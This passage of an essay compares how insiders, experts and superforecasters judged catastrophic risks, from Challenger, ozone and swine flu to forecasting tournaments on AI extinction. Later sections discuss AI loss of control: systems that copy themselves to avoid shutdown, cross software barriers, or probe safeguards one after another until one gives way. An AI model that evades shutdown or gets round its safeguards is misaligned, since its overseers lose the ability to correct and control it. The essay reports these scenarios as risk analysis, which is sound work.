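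In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Outside consultants had estimated the risk of losing a shuttle during launch before the accident, because NASA planned to launch a plutonium-powered spacecraft and the government required a safety analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes how they reached their estimates. In a study published between 1979 and 1982, the J. H. Wiggins Company noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between one time in 59 and one time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract decided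 that this history was out of date and told Wiggins to assume a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each of the shuttle's two boosters, and to consider one in 10,000 as well. Wiggins therefore estimated the chance of losing a shuttle during launch at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

In 1983 Teledyne Energy Systems reviewed the same question for the Air Force. It complained of an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and concluded from the launch data that the boosters would fail about one time in 100. In 1985 NASA's Johnson Space Center made its own analysis, which put the chance of a break in a booster's case or joints, the kind of failure that destroyed Challenger a year later, at one in 100,000.

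The table treats each figure as the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight and assumes that flights were independent. The last row comes from a study for NASA completed in December 1988.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins, lower figure | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
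| Wiggins, higher figure | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Teledyne and NASA's working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 24% |
| Study after the accident | 1 in 78 | 1.7 | 27% |

The two losses were about 260,000 times more probable on the engineers' estimate than on the managers'. This comparison is slightly unfair, because some of the estimates covered only the launch and Columbia broke up on re-entry. Counting only Challenger reduces the ratio to about 260 to 1. Bryan O'Connor, a later director of shuttle operations, also remembered the managers' figure differently. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that NASA's estimate before Challenger had been one in 10,000. Two losses would still have been very improbable at that rate.

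Hindsight is a more serious problem, since Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after they had seen a shuttle explode. But Teledyne had written down much the same figure three years before the accident. We can also leave out the first 25 flights and test the estimates against only the 110 that followed. One loss in those 110 flights still favours one in 100 over one in 100,000 by about 330 to 1. This test also answers most of the complaint that the shuttle is a famous case only because it failed, since nobody in 1986 knew how the later flights would end.

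### A disagreement between insiders

NASA's managers and engineers were all insiders who could look at the same flight data. Feynman suggested two reasons for the gap in their risk estimates. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they talked so little with the engineers.

There is some evidence for each. The shuttle had powerful critics in Congress and the White House in the early 1970s, and NASA had promised something close to the safety of an airliner. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of propulsion, told IEEE Spectrum that some of his colleagues "began to confuse desire with reality". But NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, was still defending the low figure five weeks after the Challenger accident, when it no longer helped anyone's reputation. He told a congressional committee that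 the real risk was one in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He seems to have used the target as the estimate. If the shuttle had met that target, the chance of losing one in the first 25 flights would have been one in 4,000.

NASA also had a bad early experience with numerical risk assessment. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was below 5%. According to Haggai Cohen, then NASA's deputy chief engineer, the agency's head feared the damage this number could do and ended the work. The NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* blames that decision for the shuttle's risky design.

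General Electric's calculation also looks too pessimistic. Six of the seven Apollo crews that set out to land on the Moon did so and came home, and the seventh came home without landing. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of full success, the chance of six or more successes would have been about one in 10 million. NASA may have improved the spacecraft after the calculation, but it had some reason to distrust the method. Its mistake was to rely on confidence in its own designs instead of producing a better estimate.

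Records of earlier rocket failures were one source of better numbers. Louis Ullian, the Air Force officer responsible for range safety, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. The shuttle's own boosters failed once in 270 uses, but 220 of those uses came after NASA had redesigned the joint that leaked. Of the 50 boosters with the original joint, one failed, which matches Feynman's rate for mature designs.

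There had also been warning signs on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the booster's segments. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

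But Feynman admired how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group acted as a hostile customer and tried to find mistakes. Only about six serious errors had reached that stage, in more than 250,000 lines of code. The software managers presumably faced the same pressure from Congress as everyone else at NASA, so better procedures can protect insiders' judgment even when their stake is unchanged.

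The most pessimistic estimate was not always the best one. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. The manufacturer's engineers estimated one in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre one in 300, managers one in 100,000, and an independent engineer one or two in 100. In 1985 faulty sensors shut down one engine too soon, but the shuttle still reached orbit, and no engine failure destroyed a shuttle. That record is between 4 and 15 times as likely if the manufacturer's estimate was right as it is if the independent engineer's was. The comparison is less reliable because NASA rebuilt much of the engine in later years, but it suggests that an outsider with no stake can also be too pessimistic.

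### How dangerous were the early flights?

NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate what the risk had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after the accidents revealed those causes, and ended up almost ten times lower than at the start. According to a newspaper report summarised by collectSPACE, the chance of disaster was one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16. Orr (2015) cites Hamlin's paper for a slightly lower figure of one in 12 on the first flight.

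If the newspaper figures are right, the engineers were also wrong, by a factor of about ten. On those figures, NASA would be expected to lose two or three shuttles by the time of Challenger, and it lost one. But the chance of exactly one loss in those 25 flights is 19% on the reconstruction and 20% on the engineers' estimate, so the flights don't favour either. The reconstruction depends on a model that analysts built after both accidents, when they knew what to include. They may have been right to include it, but they had far more evidence than anyone had in 1981.

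Some independent evidence supports a high early risk. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new rockets have failed far more often on their early flights than risk assessments predicted. The assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and experience have removed many of its faults. Even an honest assessment of the shuttle in 1981 would therefore probably have been too optimistic.

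### Ozone, swine flu and the millennium bug

**Ozone.** In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFC manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

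For a while the evidence seemed to be shifting in the industry's favor. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 7% in 1976 and 16% in 1979, but only 2–4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Chlorine caused the loss through reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles, and nobody had included those reactions in the models. Molina and Rowland were right about the mechanism, but even they had not foreseen the worst of the damage. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a new scientific review, the company said it would stop making CFCs.

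Most of the ozone loss that Molina and Rowland feared never happened, because governments agreed in 1987 to restrict CFCs. Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year (*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, 2009). In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

**Swine flu.** Early in 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Some scientists thought the virus resembled that of 1918. Federal health officials recommended vaccinating the whole country, and about 45 million people were vaccinated before the programme stopped that December. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine seems to have caused several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary.

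*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978) describes how the experts' uncertainty disappeared as their advice moved up through the government. Specialists privately put the chance of an epidemic at between about 2% and 20%, but left those numbers out of their advice. The health secretary then wrote to the budget director: "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976." No epidemic came, which is strong evidence against his version but hardly any against the specialists' estimates, since even the highest gave an 80% chance of no epidemic. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the advisory committee, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus showed signs of spreading, which would have been sensible on any of the private estimates.

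**The millennium bug.** Much of the alarm about the year 2000 came from programmers, who knew the software well. Many of them also earned money from repairs, so they stood to gain from alarm, whereas reactor companies stood to gain from reassurance. Edward Yardeni, an outsider who was chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, was one of the few people to state odds. He put the chance of a global recession caused by the bug at 70%, and kept to that figure through most of 1999, when he knew that repairs were well under way. No such recession happened, which favours a hypothetical forecast of 5% over his by about 3 to 1.

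The bug did cause some harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The programmers were right that unrepaired software would fail, but the Sheffield case does not show how bad the failures would have been without any repairs.

### How many warnings are false alarms?

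For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner searched the literature for every case in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a danger that was not real. They found 88 and checked the science and political history of each. In many cases the danger turned out to be real, in others scientists were still arguing about it, and in some the government had never acted on the alarm.

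In a later account of the review, Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of the 88 cases as false alarms. These were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that American officials wrongly expected to return in force in 1971.

That account appeared in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a project of the European Environment Agency. The first volume, from 2001, contained 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, benzene, CFCs and mad cow disease. The editors asked when someone first gave a credible warning, what governments did about it, and what harm the delay caused. In nearly every case, governments waited years or decades to act.

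In all 14 cases the danger proved real, because the editors chose them that way. They also looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to supply some. The representatives pointed them to *Facts Versus Fears*, a 1998 American collection of about 25 supposed health scares, but declined to write up the strongest half-dozen. The editors were left with a few possible false alarms, including the millennium bug.

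These reviewers already favoured precaution, which could have affected their verdicts. Tickner had edited a book supporting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before the evidence is complete. The Agency presented its histories as lessons in applying that principle. The rule that a case does not count while scientists still disagree is especially important because it is very hard to prove that a chemical does no harm. A reviewer who distrusted regulation could take the same 88 cases, ask how many of the dangers had been proved, and report many more false alarms. Hansen and colleagues could have reduced this problem by having people from both camps classify the cases separately.

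Four of the critics' 88 accusations survived a strict check, but this doesn't show what share of all warnings were false, because nobody has counted all the warnings. The review also excludes alarms that governments ignored, so it would leave out the fears about colliders and most of Bailey's failed prophecies. Most of the hazards in these collections were substances that harmed people gradually, which gave scientists decades to gather evidence while the damage was still limited.

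## Do subject experts or skilled generalists forecast better?

Historians pick cases like the Space Shuttle after they know how things turned out. Psychologists can avoid this by asking many people in advance for probabilities on the same questions and scoring every answer. Most of these tests have covered politics over months or a few years, so they are only indirect evidence about who can judge a new technology's worst accidents.

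### Political experts and the first superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the longest test and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same, over periods of about one to ten years. On average, the experts scored slightly worse than they would have by giving each outcome a one in three chance, and clearly worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. They were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than outside them.

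The people judging unfamiliar subjects in this study were experts in something else, although people often cite it as proof that generalists beat experts. Leech and Yagudin (2022) point out in their research review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, that nobody had yet identified any skilled amateurs.

The research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 that identified skilled amateurs. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered thousands of volunteers as the Good Judgment Project. The questions were about world politics and economics, and most resolved within a year. Each year the project gave the name "superforecasters" to its most accurate 2%, and most of them stayed near the top the following year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters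 were more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics than the other volunteers, and that they spent longer on their forecasts and revised them more often. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance.

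That shows superforecasters are better than other volunteers. No one has directly compared them with intelligence analysts who have access to secret information, though a more popular claim is that they beat those analysts by about 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, describe the closest comparison. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market in which analysts traded on the outcomes.

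Those methods pooled forecasts from several dozen superforecasters and many more ordinary volunteers, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. When the volunteers used their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, but the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. At least part of the 34.7% therefore came from a better way of combining forecasts.

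The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their own subjects. One commenter on the review imagined a Horn of Africa specialist predicting the price of the rouble. On the other hand, the analysts had chosen to take part, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) warns that people who volunteer for such markets may forecast better than their colleagues.

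The best study that Leech and Yagudin found tested forecasts of disease outbreaks, mostly no more than a few months ahead. Health professionals and practised forecasters did about equally well. An unpublished extension compared a crowd of each, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Leech and Yagudin thought expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, but they were only 40% confident.

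Other research asks whether experts judge risks better than lay people do. These studies usually ask people to rate or rank the dangers of activities and technologies without setting a deadline, so the answers can seldom be checked against outcomes. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine of them in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2001. They found little evidence that experts' judgments differ from the public's, or that experts are more accurate. The early studies had weak methods. For example, the Oregon survey that found the public afraid of nuclear power and professionals calm about it included only 15 professionals. Later studies compared experts with lay people who also differed in sex, age or social background, which can affect how people see risk. The review did not show that lay people were as accurate as experts.

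### A tournament about human extinction

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, began a tournament on the largest risks of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

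According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers paid for accurate forecasts of nearer events, arguments that persuaded other people, and correct guesses about what others would say, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Paying people to guess each other's answers can reward careful thought about a question that will never be settled, but it can also reward conformity.

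The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Experts' figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
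| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI. But the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by nuclear war, a danger people have studied for 80 years, was also about seven times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war too. Knowledge of AI therefore can't explain the whole gap. Part of it probably comes from how the two groups treat unlikely events in general, and from who signed up.

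The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Most of the AI experts also seem to have been outside specialists, because the organisers selected people for their publications and work on these risks. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

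The superforecasters don't represent all skilled generalists either. On Metaculus, a forecasting website with a good record, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in mid-2022 to 15% a year later. But Metaculus is popular with people who worry about AI, so it also has a selection problem.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a companion survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had either thought about the subject already or often worked with probabilities. But even a small fraction of the millionfold effect could exceed the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

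Months of argument changed few participants' minds. When the organisers went back to some participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

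The experts did better on AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
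| Score on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | – |

All four outcomes resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models. Treated as one surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. The experts were also surprised, having given each outcome less than a 50% chance.

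On green technology, however, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about green technology. Their advantage on AI could therefore come from optimism about technology as much as from a better understanding of AI.

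As in Tetlock's first study, simple rules did at least as well as the typical participant, whether they assumed no change or extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

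Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks up to 2100. The 38 questions are too few to rule out a weak link, but the results give no reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up a larger panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Unlike the 2022 tournament, the panel clearly includes insiders. The surveys are fairly quick, with experts spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

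The panel has already underestimated AI at least once. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set was small, so 33% meant about five problems out of 15.

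AI progress nearly overtook a second forecast within weeks. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported a model that could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

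Superforecasters have moved further than experts in response to recent AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings that the same people gave nine months apart of how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel's definition requires a system to outperform top professionals at almost all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost.

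The two groups also gave similar answers about serious accidents. In a survey that ended in June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, based on two different assumptions about how AI develops up to 2030.

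| AI-caused catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't show whether the old gap on catastrophe has closed, because the published summary gives them only for experts. Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about smaller accidents, which suggests that superforecasters accept that AI can do serious damage, but it doesn't show that they have changed their minds about extinction.

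A looser definition of catastrophe produces much higher estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the definition included $100 billion in losses, or large-scale damage to democracy or privacy, even if nobody died.

### Why 22 people could not agree

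In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the causes of the disagreement over AI. It recruited 11 "concerned" domain experts and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts, whose forecasts therefore do not represent those of AI experts as a whole.

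The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Even this small change owed little to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI.

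Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

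Both sides expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop dangerous goals, thought killing everyone would remain difficult, and expected society to respond better to the danger.

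Some of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Those outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being. Some sceptics said even a 1% risk of extinction was high and that governments should take it seriously. The two groups therefore agreed more about what to worry about than their forecasts for 2100 suggest.

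### Why skill at predicting benchmarks may not carry over

For AI to cause extinction, someone has to build a very capable system, the system has to develop or receive a harmful goal, and it has to overcome people's attempts to stop it. A correct forecast of a mathematics score mainly helps with the first step, on which the 22 participants already agreed. Dividing each group's final forecast of extinction by its forecast of very capable AI gives the chance of extinction if such AI is built, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. These figures are approximate because the forecasts are medians, but almost all of the disagreement must be about the later steps, and a benchmark score is poor evidence about those.

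The 2022 tournament had a similar result. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the experts' estimate without that assumption.

The panel's own experts think faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, so errors in benchmark forecasts matter somewhat. Suppose progress could only be slow or rapid, and someone raised their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 80%. On the panel's figures, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would more than double, from 3.6% to 8.4%. That increase is important, but much smaller than the eightfold gap over extinction in the 2022 tournament.

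Superforecasters have also had little practice with very small probabilities. Their tournaments used the *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% scores on average less than 0.0001 points worse per question than one who says 0.1%. A tenfold error therefore hardly affects a forecaster's ranking, but in a forecast of extinction it could change whether a government acts.

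AI forecasting systems are a recent example of skill on one kind of question transferring poorly to a closely related kind. An analysis by the institute in July 2026 put them level with superforecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute had found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The systems have improved since, and people may transfer their skills better than machines do.

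Tetlock is now involved in a project that uses AI systems to forecast AI disasters of different sizes. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that these systems put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. He sees an advantage in also asking about smaller losses of life and money, because people can observe them and they may be informative about the larger risks. That depends on whether small and large disasters have similar causes. A run of AI-assisted frauds, for example, would reveal little about whether people could keep control of a system more capable than they are.

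AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects all such numbers as a basis for policy. It argues that forecasters of AI extinction have neither a set of similar past events to count nor a tested theory to calculate from, unlike forecasters of asteroid impacts, where the physics is well understood. It doesn't object to forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the institute's panel. If the argument is right, neither the experts' 3% nor the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves much weight, however well each group predicts next year's test scores.

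## Can these cases serve as a reference class for AI?

A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting estimate. Reactors, gene-splicing and colliders might supply two estimates for AI, one of how often a feared technology turns out to be catastrophic and one of how far wrong its builders tend to be about the danger. A case can be useful for one estimate but not the other. No reactor could have ended humanity, so the safety record of reactors is almost no evidence about extinction, but it is still a good test of how well insiders judged their own machines.

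### How AI differs from the older cases

The features in this table could all affect who judges a danger well.

| Feature | Reactors | Gene cloning in K-12 | Colliders | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled theory | For the physics, but not for how parts fail together | Partly, and mostly among infectious-disease specialists | Mostly, with gaps about strangelets and black holes | No |
| Countable trials | About 21,000 reactor-years | Hundreds of millions of experiments | Years of running, plus natural collisions | Very many, but each generation of systems is new |
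| Insiders' stake | Selling or promoting reactors | Continuing their research, and some patents | Running their experiments | Revenue, shares and a lead over rivals |
| Containment | A strong building around most reactors | Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories | None that would stop the feared disasters | Software barriers, which some systems have already crossed |
| Hazard acts on its own | No | It multiplies but does not plan | It might grow but does not plan | It can pursue a goal and look for ways round obstacles |

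Where theory is settled, people who know it have a large advantage over generalists. Physicists cited the existence of old white dwarfs as evidence against dangerous black holes, an argument that a lawyer or professional forecaster was unlikely to think of. For AI, the central question is whether people could keep control of a system more capable than they are, and nobody has a tested theory of that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of AI scientists, reports that experts disagree about how likely *loss of control* is, meaning that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. There was broad agreement that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the capabilities for this.

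AI has had many trials, but the systems keep changing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the chance of losing control may rise with a system's capabilities, because a system needs skills such as hacking and deception to escape human control. The possible damage rises too. If that is right, the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones, just as safe cloning in *E. coli* K-12 was poor evidence about cloning toxin genes. Reactors are easier to judge from their record, because a reactor changes little over twenty years.

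Reactors and colliders also don't try to get round their safeguards. Rasmussen's team could treat a valve failure and a pump failure as separate events unless something physical linked them. An AI agent working towards a goal may test one safeguard after another until it finds a weak one, so multiplying their failure rates could greatly underestimate the risk. Bacteria are the older hazard most like AI, because they multiply and adapt. But infectious-disease specialists could list the traits that K-12 lacked and be confident that it would not suddenly acquire them all. Specialists would have to rewrite an equivalent list for AI with each new generation of models.

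These differences weaken the case for deferring to either AI insiders or forecasters. Insiders see new systems first but have no tested theory to apply to them, and forecasters have no long record of similar events to draw on.

### Insiders who warn

In the disputes over reactors and colliders, the people who ran the machines mostly offered reassurance, whereas many AI insiders warn of danger. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, once put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, according to a lecture transcript from Gresham College (2023). The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports two estimates from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the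 risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

These are estimates of different things. Amodei included harm that people might do with AI, and a disaster for civilisation need not kill everyone. Williams assumed that nobody acts, so his overall estimate could be much lower if he expects governments to step in. All the figures are still far above the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100.

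Some outside commentators are also calmer. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that the danger will eventually need attention, but argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. It rejects the industry's view that general intelligence is only years away. Its conclusion therefore depends on how fast AI progresses, which both experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated.

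The division between worried insiders and calm outsiders is far from complete. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, stresses that the scientists who warn of extinction include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist. Hinton left Google in 2023. Like a retired reactor designer, he still has his knowledge but has lost much of his stake in the technology going ahead.

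The older cases suggest opposite conclusions about AI. The true risk may be even higher than AI insiders say if the lesson of nuclear power is that insiders understate danger, or much lower if the lesson of gene-splicing is that alarmed insiders overstate it. To choose between these conclusions, we have to ask why AI insiders are worried.

Insiders' warnings about AI may serve their own interests. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) lists several suspicions about the executives who called for a slowdown that September: they may want relief from a ruinously expensive race, a cosy cartel with friendly regulators, a way to head off outside regulation, or recognition of their importance to national security. The Week quotes similar doubts from *National Review*, while the *Financial Times* concluded instead that people who have competed so hard deserve a hearing when they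 ask to slow down. The firms have a lot at stake, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

An executive's warning is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a self-interested executive might issue one whether or not the danger was real. This suspicion applies much less to an employee who resigns, such as Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who quit and then accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

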